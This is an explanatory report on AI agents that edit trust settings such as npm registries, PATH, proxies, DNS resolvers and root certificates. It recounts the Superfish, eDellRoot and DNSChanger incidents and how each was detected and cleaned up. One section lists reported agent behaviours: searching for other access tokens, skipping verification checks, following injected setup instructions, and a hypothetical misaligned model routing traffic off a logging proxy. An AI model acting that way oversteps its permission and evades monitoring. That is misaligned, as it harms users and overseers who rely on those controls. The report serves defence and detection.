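# AI agents that change the trust settings of their own environment, and how such changes are noticed

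## What a trust anchor is and how changing one redirects later actions

In computer security, a trust anchor is a key or authority that a system accepts as genuine without checking it against anything else. Every chain of checks has to end somewhere. A browser confirms a website's identity by following signatures from one certificate to the next until it reaches a certificate already on its own list. Ordinary software has similar end points that involve no cryptography. A package manager, a program that downloads and installs other software, fetches from whatever server its settings name. A terminal searches an ordered list of folders and runs the first program it finds with the name the user typed.

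An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions such as running commands and editing files. A coding agent mostly edits content, such as source code, tests and documentation, but it occasionally makes a configuration change, which is an edit to a setting that affects later actions. A reviewer would look for a bad line of source code in the file that contains it, whereas a bad setting has its effect elsewhere, when a program next reads it.

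### The strict sense and the wider one

A trust anchor is a public or symmetric key that a system trusts because someone built it into the hardware or software, or delivered it securely by a separate channel, and not because another trusted entity vouches for it. This definition, from the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the most general of those NIST has collected from its publications. Several of the others describe a certification authority, an organization that signs certificates for others, or the certificate of such an authority. NIST also refers readers to a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. *Trust Anchor Format* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010) adds that data attached to the key can limit what the key can be used for.

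Reddy and Wallace (2010) point out in *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* that trust anchors have "only local significance". Each machine or application has its own store of them, which the maker of the operating system, an employer or the user may have filled. An anchor is often a self-signed certificate, so nothing inside it proves that it belongs in the store. People have to compare its fingerprint with a copy from an authoritative source. An anchor in the store also tends to be trusted for more than anyone intended. If an administrator installs a key so that one application can check timestamps, a second application that reads the same store may accept that key for certificates as well. In 2010, Reddy and Wallace complained, there was no standard way to list a store's contents, and a single machine might have several stores that did not match.

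None of these definitions covers a registry address, a search path, a proxy or a name server. This report calls those trust anchors too, though no standards body backs that usage, because software treats them in the same way, acting on the value without checking it against anything else. The University of Bamberg's *Untrusted Search Path*, a copy of an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws, provides some precedent for the grouping. The entry starts with programs that look for files in a list of folders an outsider can alter, then extends the problem to any critical resource that the product trusts.

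A drawback of the wider usage is that it puts settings of unequal strength under one name. A false root certificate defeats the certificate check, while a false name server may only send a browser to a machine that then fails that check.

### How software consults each setting

A trust anchor in the strict sense is a root certificate in a certificate store. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, describes how Chrome checks a website's certificate as of November 2025. The website presents a certificate that ties its domain name to a public key. Chrome then tries to build a path from that certificate to a root it trusts, checking that the dates are valid, that the keys are strong enough and that no blocked authority appears in the path. If Chrome does not recognize the issuer, the user can see a warning page. Chrome ships with its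 own list of roots, but on Windows and macOS it also automatically uses root certificates that a user or employer has added to the operating system's stores.

Once someone has added a root, whoever holds the matching private key can generally produce certificates for other people's websites, and the browser will accept them. Chrome requires certificates that lead back to a root in its own list to appear in public logs, and it caps their lifetime. Chromium presents these as additional rules for that list, not for locally added roots. The exception is connections over QUIC, a newer transport protocol, where Chrome lets local decisions remove trust but not add it. Otherwise, the user can observe only that no warning appears.

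A package registry is a server from which a package manager downloads software. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, sends the registry a package's name and version and receives the package. According to npm's *registry* page, npm uses its own public registry by default, but users can set any compatible one instead. After such a change, npm requests packages by the same names but downloads them from a different server.

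PATH is the ordered list of folders that a system searches for a program. The University of Manchester's *PATH* page explains that the system goes through the folders in order and runs the first match. It skips this search if the command includes the program's location. If a new folder is added to the front of the list, any program in it runs instead of programs with the same name in later folders, even though the user types the same command as before. *Command Search and Execution*, a section of GNU's manual for the Bash shell, explains that Bash remembers where it found a program to avoid searching again. A terminal that is already open can therefore keep using the old copy of a tool after a new one is placed in an earlier folder, while a new terminal finds the new copy.

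A proxy setting diverts traffic through a go-between. The Tor Project's *proxy* entry, written for users of the Tor anonymity network, explains that the client sends its message to the proxy, the proxy passes the request on, and the service at the far end sees only the proxy. An IETF draft on proxying lists what a client needs to use one, which is little more than a host name and a port number. Whoever runs that host can see where the traffic is going and can read or alter anything unencrypted.

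A DNS resolver is a server that turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Most computers run only a stub resolver, a small program that relies on a fuller resolver elsewhere to complete the lookup. Some of these resolvers deliberately change their answers, for example to keep users away from malware sites. The RFC Editor, which publishes the IETF's specifications, notes in its glossary of DNS terms that a stub resolver generally cannot detect whether the resolver it relies on does this, or what it changes. So if a computer's resolver setting changes, a program that looks up a familiar name may receive an unfamiliar address in a reply that looks normal.

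These settings also affect one another. An uncompromised certificate store limits what a malicious resolver or proxy can do, because an impostor's server cannot produce a certificate that the browser accepts. Adding a root certificate that the impostor controls removes that limit. One short file can hold several of these settings. npm's *Config* page lists the registry address, the proxies and the certificate authorities trusted for registry connections as settings that can go in the same file.

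### One line and 200 dependencies

In a harmless example, a company has a JavaScript project with 200 dependencies, outside packages it needs to run. So far npm has downloaded them from the public registry. The company then sets up a mirror, a local copy of that registry, and a developer changes the project to use it.

npm reads its settings from the command line, from environment variables (values that a running program inherits from the one that started it) and from four files, which apply to one project, one user, the whole installation and npm itself. Where they conflict, the project's file beats the user's, and so on down. Each file, as npm describes the format, is a list of keys and values, so the registry address takes up one line. The developer replaces the address on that line. No source file changes, the list of 200 dependencies is the same as before, and the tests still pass. Nothing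 downloads, either. On the next clean install, npm asks the mirror for all 200 packages, unless some belong to a named group for which the settings give a separate registry.

A lockfile does not fully prevent this. It records the exact version of each package and, usually, the address it came from, so that every install gives the same result. But according to npm, an address on its public registry is treated as referring to whichever registry the settings currently name. An old lockfile therefore follows the new setting without being edited. The lockfile also records a hash, or fingerprint, of each package, which normally causes an error if a server supplies different contents for a version already on record. This check does not protect newly added packages or upgrades, because the lockfile has no earlier hash for them.

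Restoring only the original registry setting may undo very little of the change. According to the npm 8 documentation, if someone creates a lockfile while a custom registry is set, later installs keep using that registry even after the setting changes again. In npm 12, the lockfile's remaining references to the custom registry may cause a visible failure, because by default npm 12 refuses packages from URLs whose host differs from the configured registry's.

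The change to the mirror was a good one, but it has the same properties that make a bad one hard to catch. It is small, and a reviewer can't judge its reach from its size, because the one line that redirected 200 packages could have redirected 2,000. Its effect is also delayed. Nothing happens when the file is edited, and the developer later installs packages with the usual command, so someone who reviews either event alone sees nothing odd. Finally, the change outlasts the session. The agent may finish its task and shut down, but the file stays, and if the developer commits it to the shared repository, colleagues and build servers inherit it too.

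The change persists because the value is stored in a setting. The same address given on the command line would have applied to only one command. A state snapshot, which records the setting's full current value, can therefore reveal a change long after the edit itself is no longer visible.

### Legitimate work needs the same edits

Companies change all of these settings on purpose. Many run a proxy that decrypts employees' traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again under the company's own certificate. Each employee's machine must trust the company's root, or nearly every website would trigger a warning. According to slides from an IETF meeting, enterprises now widely use the older type of web proxy to enforce policy. Filtering name servers are also common, and the RFC Editor notes that some users choose them for the filtering while others get them without being told.

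Makers of coding agents document the same edits for their customers. Anthropic's *Enterprise network configuration* explains how to use environment variables or a settings file to run Claude Code, its coding agent, behind a corporate proxy and with custom certificate authorities. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default trusts both the operating system's certificate store and a bundled list from Mozilla, so a company's inspection proxy works without further setup once its root certificate is in the operating system's store. This default also means that a root certificate anyone adds to that store can affect the agent's own connections.

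The address of a company mirror and the address of an attacker's server go on the same line in the same format. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know who runs the server, who asked for the change and for what task, none of which is on the line. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues more generally that the security question is whether the right person authorized this specific action within the scope of this task, and that an agent's possession of a valid credential does not answer it. Similarly, write access to a settings file shows that the agent was able to make the edit, but is no evidence that anybody wanted it.

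A list of approved values would settle many cases. A company with only one mirror, for example, could treat any other address as wrong on sight. But the list is outside knowledge that somebody has to keep up to date, and an approved value can still be in the wrong place. The public registry is a legitimate server, but it is the wrong one for a project that the company allows to install only from its mirror.

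### Four reasons an agent might make a wrong edit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions by AI agents. In auto mode, AI classifiers approve or block the agent's actions in place of the user. The list covers all kinds of actions, from deleting branches to leaking data, but each cause has a clear example among configuration changes.

The first item on the list is overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit an authentication error and searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. With a registry, the equivalent would be an agent that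 finds a package missing from the company mirror and points the project at the public server instead. The install succeeds, but the project permanently stops using the mirror. Anthropic calls this behavior tricky to catch because there is no hostile reasoning to find.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far its action reaches. Anthropic's example is an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. This can easily happen with npm, which layers project settings over user settings. An agent that means to change one project but edits the user's configuration file changes the default for every project that user has.

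In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a setup guide in a downloaded project might tell the reader to switch to a particular registry. Anthropic's classifier is not given the planted text. Anthropic argues that it seldom needs it, because sending secret values to an outside address conflicts with what the user wanted, whatever prompted the action. A registry change is harder to judge, because legitimate setup guides give the same instruction. The classifier needs information about which servers the user trusts, and by default it treats only the code repository in which the agent is working as trusted.

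The remaining cause is a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. Such a model could, for instance, move its traffic off a proxy that keeps logs, and the change would persist in later sessions. At the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. That statement is not evidence about later models.

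Anthropic's approach is to block the action in all four cases. Its block rules cover changes to the agent's own permission settings, among many other things. The motive therefore hardly matters for stopping an edit in advance, but it matters a good deal for the cleanup. If an overeager agent moved a project to the public registry, restoring the original line may be nearly enough. If the address came from an attacker, every package downloaded in the meantime is suspect, and restoring the line doesn't remove those packages.

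## Certificate stores: Superfish and eDellRoot

In 2014 and 2015, Lenovo and Dell sold computers whose certificate stores included a root certificate that the owners had not asked for. Lenovo's helped insert advertisements into web pages, and Dell's belonged to a support tool. In both cases the matching private key was also on the computer, so anyone who copied it could impersonate nearly any website to owners of the affected machines.

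### An advertising program with its own root

Lenovo's root certificate came with VisualDiscovery, a program from the Californian company Superfish. When a shopper's cursor passed over a product picture, the program covered part of the page with pop-up ads for similar products. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint, *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc.*, Superfish already sold a program of this kind, but Lenovo wanted the ads to appear in several browsers, including any the customer installed later. To do this, Superfish licensed an interception tool from another company, Komodia.

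With this tool, VisualDiscovery ran as a proxy on the laptop and added a self-signed root certificate to the Windows certificate store so that it could read encrypted traffic too. When the user opened a secure website, the program made its own connection to the site, decrypted the response, and gave the browser a certificate for the site that the program had signed. The browser accepted this certificate because of the new root. VisualDiscovery could therefore see passwords, Social Security numbers and email. According to the FTC, it sent Superfish much less, mainly the addresses of pages visited, the text next to product pictures, and an identifier for the laptop.

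Owners had little chance of finding out that the program intercepted their traffic. It had no desktop icon and did not appear in the Start menu's list of programs. A pop-up appeared once, on the first visit to a shopping site, and did not mention the interception. Closing it counted as agreeing. A small link let people opt out, but this stopped only the ads, while the proxy kept running. Superfish had warned Lenovo that antivirus companies might flag Komodia's tool, but the FTC alleged that Lenovo approved it without asking for further information.

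Lenovo began selling laptops with VisualDiscovery in August 2014. More than 750,000 people in the United States bought one, and over half of them got the version with the root certificate. In December 2014 Lenovo began installing a second version that did not interfere with encrypted sites or add a root certificate. It did not update the laptops it had already sold, and it kept shipping laptops with the first version.

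### One private key for every owner

VisualDiscovery signed certificates on the laptop, so the private key had to be there too. That was already risky, and Superfish increased the risk by using the same root and private key on every laptop. Anyone who extracted the key from one copy of the program could forge certificates that every laptop with that root would accept. If each laptop had made its own key, a thief could have used a stolen key to deceive only the laptop it came from.

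The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, confirmed that the same root had signed all 44,000 Superfish certificates it had collected from people's browsers (EFF, 2015). By then somebody had posted the root's private key online, so an attacker who controlled part of a user's network connection could pose as the user's bank or webmail provider, and the browser would show no warning.

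Attackers could exploit a second flaw without the key. VisualDiscovery did not adequately check websites' certificates before replacing them with its own. If an impostor's site presented an invalid certificate, VisualDiscovery replaced it with one the browser trusted, so the browser gave no warning. According to the FTC's summary of EFF's data, owners of these laptops had visited sites with invalid certificates without being warned. The evidence of theft is weaker. Some customers reported fraud on their bank accounts and credit cards within months of buying a laptop, but the complaint does not trace any of it to the root certificate.

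Other companies had made the same mistake before. *Analyzing Forged SSL Certificates in the Wild* (Huang, Rice and colleagues, 2014) describes Cyberoam network filtering devices that had all shared one private key. The manufacturer reportedly issued a patch that gave each device its own key.

### Who noticed

Signs of the problem were visible for about five months before it became public. A security researcher told Lenovo in September 2014 that VisualDiscovery was causing problems with encrypted websites, which led to the second version. EFF's certificate collection, to which volunteers contribute through a Firefox add-on, contained Superfish certificates from as early as October, though EFF published its count only after the news broke. One customer could not log on to an employer's private network because that network did not recognize the Superfish certificate, and Superfish could not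 change which certificates the network accepted.

*Superfish and TLS* (Dunn, 2017) recounts that the case became public on February 18, 2015, through a tweet by Chris Palmer, a security researcher at Google. Palmer had been discussing the odd certificates with others on Twitter and bought a Lenovo Yoga 2 Pro for $600. According to a news story linked by MacSurfer, he opened Bank of America's website on the new laptop and checked who had signed its certificate. The signer was Superfish, when it should have been the certificate authority VeriSign. Palmer later confirmed that another person's Lenovo had the same private key. Any owner could have opened the same certificate details, but few would have had a reason to or known which name to expect.

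Lenovo's account of what it knew is hard to reconcile with the FTC's. In a statement quoted by The Register (2015), the company said it had ordered preloading to stop in January because users complained about the experience, and that it learned of the vulnerability only on February 20. The FTC dates the researcher's report to September and says that laptops with the program kept shipping until about February 20. The accounts are partly compatible, because laptops prepared before January could still have been in the warehouse, and the FTC's complaint does not say that the September report mentioned the shared key. But Lenovo had known for months that something was wrong with how the program handled encrypted sites, and had thought the problem serious enough to change the product.

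### Removing the program and the root

On February 20, the US government's computer emergency team issued an alert, *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, warning that uninstalling VisualDiscovery did not remove the certificate. The alert is now on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An owner who uninstalled the program would have seen the ads disappear and might reasonably have thought the problem was fixed, but the laptop would still have trusted a root certificate whose private key was public.

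Lenovo first published instructions for removing the program and its certificate by hand, then released an automated tool. In a February 20 statement, quoted in Engadget's *How could Lenovo miss its Superfish security hole?* (2015), it said it was also working with Microsoft and the antivirus company McAfee to have their products remove both for people who never visited Lenovo's website. Microsoft's antivirus software soon did so, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft helps out partner Lenovo, deletes Superfish 'crapware' and rogue cert*. Microsoft also added Superfish to a removal tool that Windows Update delivers every month. The trade magazine CIO reported that by February 25 Microsoft's tools were finding about 3,000 affected PCs a day, and soon fewer than 1,000. Judging from Microsoft's figures, about 250,000 had been cleaned by March 4. The response was fast, but that total is equal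 to only a third of the affected laptops sold in the United States alone. Other tools and careful owners dealt with some of the rest, and nobody has published a count of the laptops that kept the root certificate.

Firefox had to be cleaned separately because it had its own certificate store, and some cleanup tools checked only the Windows store. VisualDiscovery had added its root to the Firefox store too, although some people had assumed that Firefox users were safe. Mozilla's *Getting Superfish out of Firefox* (2015) announced an automatic fix on February 27 that deleted the root from Firefox only if VisualDiscovery was gone. Deleting the root while the program was still running would have made Firefox reject every certificate that VisualDiscovery gave it, and the user could not have opened any secure website.

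Komodia had other customers, and the CERT Coordination Center (2015), a Carnegie Mellon University group that tracks software vulnerabilities, told users of those customers' products that they also had to remove the certificates separately and that the certificates' names were likely to vary. Threatpost reported that Microsoft would start removing programs on March 31, 2016 if they put ads into web pages by any means other than the browser's official extension system. Some shops were still selling laptops with the original VisualDiscovery as late as June 2015, four months after the alert.

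On September 5, 2017, Lenovo agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle with the FTC, Connecticut and 31 other states (Fortune, 2017). That is less than five dollars for each laptop sold in the United States with the program. The other terms may have cost more. The FTC required Lenovo to run a comprehensive security program for 20 years and have an independent party assess it every two years. The order also barred Lenovo from misrepresenting certain preinstalled software and required it to get customers' express consent.

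### eDellRoot, a certificate that came back

Dell repeated part of the mistake within months of the Superfish alert. In August 2015, a support program called Dell Foundation Services began adding a root named eDellRoot, along with the root's private key, to the Windows store on some Dell computers. In a statement of November 23, Dell (2015) said the certificate helped its online support staff identify a customer's computer model. Dell was not intercepting traffic, as Superfish had, but an attacker with the key could do so, and could also sign malicious software so that it seemed to come from a trusted source.

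Dell thanked three customers, Hanno Böck, Joe Nord and Kevin Hicks, for reporting the problem, and wrote that it had learned of it that day. Böck, a security journalist, says that Dell had received a warning weeks earlier and never replied. As with Lenovo, outsiders found the root certificate, and the company acted once the matter was public.

Deleting the certificate was not enough at first, because Dell Foundation Services put it back. The CERT Coordination Center's *Dell Foundation Services installs root certificate and private key (eDellRoot)* (2015) explained that the owner also had to remove the part of the program that did this. It also suggested a more durable remedy, moving the certificate to the Windows list of untrusted certificates. An entry on that list stays in force even if a program adds the certificate to the trusted store again, so the new copy is of no use to anyone holding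 the key.

On November 24, Dell began sending out an update that looked for eDellRoot and removed it. The next day it announced a second certificate, DSDTestProvider, after Böck and a reader commenting under its first statement had pointed it out. It came with a program that customers had downloaded from Dell's support site between October 20 and November 24. Dell advised people who had already removed eDellRoot to go through the process again. On November 30, Microsoft put both certificates on the untrusted list that Windows PCs download automatically. That ended the problem for most machines with an internet connection, even if their owners didn't know the certificates existed. This was a week after eDellRoot became public and about three months after Dell had started installing it.

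### Why the laptop saw nothing and the website could

A browser on one of these laptops ran its usual checks, and they all passed. Nothing on the machine recorded which authority should have signed the bank's certificate. Some websites in those years used key pinning, which tells browsers to accept only particular keys for a site, but this did not help. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the pinning check when a certificate led to a locally added root. Browser makers created this exception, which also accommodates antivirus products and company inspection proxies, and Superfish benefited from it.

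The website's operator is better placed to notice a substituted certificate, because the operator knows which certificate the site sent. Huang and colleagues, two of whom worked at Facebook, used this to look for substitutions there. They added a small Flash program to a small random sample of page views. A few seconds after the page loaded, the program opened its own connection to Facebook, recorded the certificate it received, and sent back a copy for comparison with the genuine ones. Between November 2012 and March 2013 they collected 3,447,719 readable certificates, of which 6,845, or 0.2%, were not Facebook's.

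Most of the forgeries came from products people had installed on purpose. Four antivirus brands, Bitdefender, ESET, BullGuard and Kaspersky, accounted for 82% of all the forgeries. An advertising program called Sendori produced 330. Another 112 named an unknown issuer that turned out to be malware, which had reached users in at least 45 countries. The data predate Superfish, so they don't measure how common it was.

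The 0.2% may well be too low. More than a third of the reports contained no certificate because the Flash program could not open its connection, and the researchers attributed most of these failures to firewalls. Networks with strict firewalls are also likely to have inspection proxies. Some workplaces probably blocked Facebook altogether.

Durumeric and colleagues instead looked for mismatches between a browser's name and its encryption methods. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports, and each browser family has a recognizable list. The browser also sends its name and version when it requests a page. An interception product usually passes that name along but makes its own connection to the website, with its own list. If a server receives a request that names Chrome but comes with a list Chrome could not have produced, something is intercepting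 the connection. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016, at Mozilla's update servers, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites. They also compared the security of each intercepted connection with what the user's browser would have achieved by itself.

| Where they measured | Connections intercepted | Of these, less secure | Of these, severely broken |
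|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US only | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The figures for lost security come from the paper's results. Its introduction gives higher figures for the "less secure" column (97%, 32% and 54%) without explaining the difference, so these figures are best treated as approximate. The Cloudflare interception rate is also uncertain. It was initially 31%, but much of that was probably automated traffic posing as ordinary browsers, so the researchers limited the sample to large US networks that mainly serve people at home, at work or on phones.

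Even the lowest of the three rates is 20 times the rate Huang and colleagues found. Durumeric and colleagues could not fully explain the gap, but they suspected that the Flash method had missed many phones and company networks. Their own method also misses any product that copies the browser's list exactly. They attributed only 1% of the interception on the shopping sites to malware, a category that included Superfish. Antivirus software and company proxies accounted for most of the intercepted connections they could identify.

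They also tested interception products, in part by presenting certificates signed with the Superfish and Dell keys, which were public by then. Half of the 20 antivirus and similar products they tested had some kind of severe weakness. This matters because users depend on these products' checks. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explains that a computer behind such a product can verify only its connection to the product, so it has to rely on the product to check the website.

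Neither method would have found eDellRoot before someone exploited it, because both detect interception as it happens, and an unused root doesn't change the connection. To find such a root, someone has to inspect the certificate store and know which certificates belong there.

### What it takes to add a root now

Superfish and Dell had the easiest way to add a root certificate, because their software came preinstalled. Programs installed later face more obstacles than they did in 2015, although Windows has changed least. When a program adds a root to one user's store, Windows shows a warning that the user must confirm. Adding a root for the whole machine requires administrator rights, but a program that already has them can do it without this warning.

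Apple closed a similar gap in macOS 11, in 2020. Before then, a script with full system privileges could mark a root certificate as trusted without anyone's approval. Now someone must enter an administrator's password. This helps only if people are careful with the password. In 2017, the Mac malware OSX/Dok prompted its victims for theirs.

Android goes further. Since Android 7 (2016), apps have ignored any root certificate the user adds, unless the app's developer chooses otherwise. Since Android 11 (2020), ordinary apps have been unable to start installing a root, so the user has to find the option in the phone's settings.

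Firefox still has its own list of roots, but since version 120, released in November 2023, it also accepts by default roots that a user or administrator has added to Windows, macOS or Android. A root added to the Windows store therefore now affects both Chrome and Firefox. This saves companies from having to configure Firefox separately, but it also removes some of the separation that Durumeric and colleagues thought was one reason for the lower interception rate among Firefox users.

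Administrators can bypass nearly all of these prompts, because company inspection proxies depend on this. Windows Group Policy, which applies settings across an organization's computers, can add a root to thousands of machines without prompting their users. Device management software does the same for Macs and employer-controlled Android phones, and Firefox has its own policies for this. On Windows, an AI agent running with administrator rights can also add a root for the whole machine without an on-screen warning.

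## DNS and proxy settings: DNSChanger and OSX/Dok

Between 2007 and 2011, malware called DNSChanger changed the DNS resolver setting on more than four million computers, sending their website lookups to servers run by a criminal group. Police arrested most of the group in November 2011. The arrests left the settings in place, and eight months later about 211,000 network addresses still depended on the servers that had replaced the group's.

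### A resolver that sent clicks elsewhere

People picked up DNSChanger by visiting certain websites or downloading software to watch videos online. The malware replaced the address of the computer's DNS resolver with that of a server controlled by the group behind it. The prosecutors' announcement of the charges, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Seven Individuals for Engineering Sophisticated Internet Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2011), described two ways the group made money from this. One was to divert clicks on search results. A person who clicked the link for Apple's iTunes arrived at an unrelated business that purported to sell Apple software, and a link to the US tax authority led to H&R Block, a tax preparation company. The other was to swap advertisements. Visitors to the Wall Street Journal's home page saw an ad for "Fashion Girl LA" in a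 space American Express had paid for.

Ad brokers paid the group for each click or display, at least $14 million in total, or only about $3.50 per computer. The money came from advertisers, so the computers' owners had no strange charge to alert them. The malware also blocked updates to antivirus software and the operating system, which might otherwise have removed it.

DNSChanger also tried to alter home routers. *Cyber Crime Remediation* (Kaeo, 2012) lists eight types of router that may have been affected and notes that there was no evidence of changed code or passwords, "only config". A home router usually tells every device on the network which resolver to use, so one edit to the router could redirect a phone that the malware had never touched. A scan of that phone, or of a laptop that got its resolver from the same router, would find nothing.

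The scheme came to light after NASA found the malware on more than 100 of its computers, according to Manhattan US Attorney Bharara (2011) in *U.S. V. Tsastsin, Et Al. Indictment Prepared Remarks*. NASA's investigators then joined the FBI's. Bharara did not say how NASA detected the infection.

### Why the arrests did not end the redirection

On November 8, 2011, Estonian police arrested six Estonians, but a seventh defendant, a Russian, remained at large. At about 3 a.m. that day, US authorities disconnected the group's servers in New York, Chicago and elsewhere.

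Disconnecting the criminals' servers, which ends most of the harm from many kinds of malware, would have cut off the victims in this case. Their computers still had the group's addresses in their settings, and a computer whose resolver doesn't answer can't find websites by name. Prosecutors asked a federal judge to appoint the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a nonprofit that develops DNS software, to run legitimate servers in place of the criminal ones for 120 days. ISC's founder, Paul Vixie, spent the night in New York moving the victims to two replacement servers, as he recounts in CircleID's *DNS Changer* (2012). The computers kept sending queries to the same addresses but began to receive correct answers.

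As the prosecutors warned, the replacement servers did not remove the malware. Conversely, eWeek's *DNSChanger Trojan* pointed out that antivirus software might remove the malware but leave the altered DNS entries behind. The operating system uses a setting regardless of which program wrote it, so a changed value can remain after the program is deleted or its owners are arrested, until someone edits it again. Superfish's root certificate survived an uninstall for the same reason. Vixie wrote that some home routers kept using ISC's servers even though none of the computers behind them still had the malware.

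The court order was due to expire in March 2012. The government asked for more time and reported that an average of 430,000 addresses had used the servers over the previous month, according to The Hacker News' *FBI get 4 more months to fight with DNSChanger* (2012). On March 5 the judge extended the deadline to July 9.

Vixie attributes the slow progress partly to technical difficulties. At first the only sure cure for an infected PC was to reinstall Windows, which most people were unwilling to do, and few knew how to check a router. People also received so many security warnings that one more made little impression. The replacement servers probably slowed progress further, because they kept victims online and so removed the one symptom most people would have acted on.

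### Checking from outside the machine

Investigators could find the affected households because DNSChanger pointed them all at a small set of addresses. Kaeo lists six blocks containing 18,688 addresses in total, or about one in every 230,000 possible IPv4 addresses. An ordinary customer had no reason to use a resolver in any of those blocks, so a query sent there was good evidence of a changed setting, and nobody needed access to the computer to see it. Although the malware could interfere with antivirus software on the machine, it couldn't hide the query from the server that received it.

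Vixie (2014), in *Testimony of Paul Vixie*, told a US Senate subcommittee that ISC's servers logged only the sender's address, the port number and the time of each query, not the names people looked up. The FBI and the Justice Department declined to receive even these records, so ISC gave them directly to researchers and cleanup teams under nondisclosure terms. Internet providers could then obtain the entries for their own networks and work out which customers to contact.

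Owners could also check their settings by visiting a test page. A reader of Krebs on Security (2012) explained that ISC's servers gave a slightly different address for the American page than other resolvers did, so people with a changed setting saw a red page and everyone else saw a green one. The test required no download or scan. Later, Facebook warned users who reached it through the group's former servers, according to a Threatpost article reposted by Vulners.

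These checks could miss a changed setting because some providers rerouted traffic for the six blocks to their own resolvers. Kaeo (2012), in *DNS Changer*, warned network operators that a customer of such a provider could see a green page while the computer's setting was still wrong. An outsider also could not tell which device in a household was responsible, or whether it was the router.

The method also counted network addresses, and many computers can share one. In June 2012 Krebs on Security called the official count conservative for this reason. On the day of the arrests, the DNS Changer Working Group, formed by security specialists to help with the cleanup, counted 551,436 addresses. The four million in the indictment covers every computer infected since 2007, some of which their owners had presumably repaired or discarded. Even so, the estimates are hard to reconcile. The security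 firm Internet Identity estimated in early February 2012 that more than three million PCs were infected. That would match the government's 430,000 addresses only if about seven infected PCs shared each address, which is possible in a large company but unlikely in a home.

### Which notices led to repairs

Wei Meng, Ruian Duan and Wenke Lee, researchers at Georgia Tech, compared how internet providers had handled the cleanup. They used anonymous infection data from the providers and questionnaires about how the providers had alerted customers. A provider that had taken no action served as the baseline. M3AAWG (2013), an anti-malware and anti-spam industry association, announced that phone calls, notices sent with bills and redirection to a special web page were among the most effective methods. Dark Reading's *How Best To Break The News To Users That They're A Bot* (2013) ranked telephone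 calls first and reported that email also helped.

Neither account gives percentages for the methods. Each provider chose its own method, which further weakens the comparison. A company willing to telephone its customers may also have had better support staff, so the calls may not fully explain its better results.

Michael Glenn of CenturyLink, a US internet provider, gave a more cautious assessment while the cleanup was still under way. In *Technical Aspects of Botnet* (2012), he rated ways of notifying customers about malware in general, with separate ratings for how well each method gets a customer's attention and how well it leads to a repair.

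| Method | Gets noticed | Leads to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Telephone call | Moderate | Very low to high |
| Postal mail | Moderate | Low |
| Text message | Low to moderate | Very low |
| Message in the web browser | Medium to high | Low to high |
| Restricted connection | Medium to high | Medium to high |

The range for telephone calls may be wide because some were recorded messages and others were conversations with a technician. Some providers did nothing, and others combined methods. Comcast wrote on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network operators, that it had used email, letters, voicemail, automated calls and increasingly persistent browser messages.

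Search engines and websites could reach people whose providers had not contacted them. On May 22, 2012, Google began showing a warning above the search results of roughly half a million people, as Menscher announced in *Notifying users affected by the DNSChanger malware* (2012). The Georgia Tech team found that Google's warnings helped even that late, and thought they would have helped more if they had started earlier. General news coverage had little effect until a few days before the deadline.

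Cloudflare let website owners add a similar warning to their pages. Cloudflare (2012) reports that more than 11,000 sites turned it on in the first week, and that just over 12,000 visitors clicked through to the instructions, equivalent to nearly 4% of the estimated number of infected computers. Cloudflare counted these people as helped, but clicking a link is weak evidence that someone repaired a router.

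Better evidence on cleanup rates comes from other infections. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,208 customers whom a European provider quarantined in 2017 because their machines were infected. The provider redirected their browsers to a page explaining the problem and limited them to 41 approved sites, including cleanup tools, webmail and banks. Customers could release themselves the first two times, and about two-thirds did. Of those, 71% had removed the infection during their first quarantine. Among customers quarantined again, 48% had removed it after the second. Cleanup rates were even higher among customers who contacted support staff or waited for automatic release after 30 days.

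*Remedying Web Hijacking*, a Google study of 760,935 incidents in 2014 and 2015, found that contacting the owner of a hijacked site directly raised the likelihood of cleanup by over 50% and shortened the infection by at least 62%. This result may not apply to home routers, because website owners presumably have more technical skill than the average household and more to lose from leaving the problem unfixed.

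### July 9, 2012

SlashGear's *DNSChanger* (2012) reported that the working group's count had fallen to 210,851 addresses by July 8, 41,557 of them in the United States. The count had dropped 62% in eight months, and the decline sped up toward the end. Scientific American's *"Doomsday Virus" Fizzles Out, Thanks to Internet Providers* puts the mid-June count at around 300,000, so nearly 90,000 addresses dropped out in the last few weeks, compared with an average of about 36,000 a month before that.

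Repairs account for only part of that decline. As the deadline approached, AT&T and Time Warner Cable set up substitute servers for their own customers (Ortutay, 2012, *Malware deadline passes, very few knocked offline*). AT&T planned to run its servers until the end of the year, and Time Warner Cable set no end date. If a provider diverted a customer's queries before they reached ISC, that customer dropped out of the count even though the wrong DNS address was still in their settings. When the FBI's servers shut down at 12:01 a.m. on July 9, few people lost their connection.

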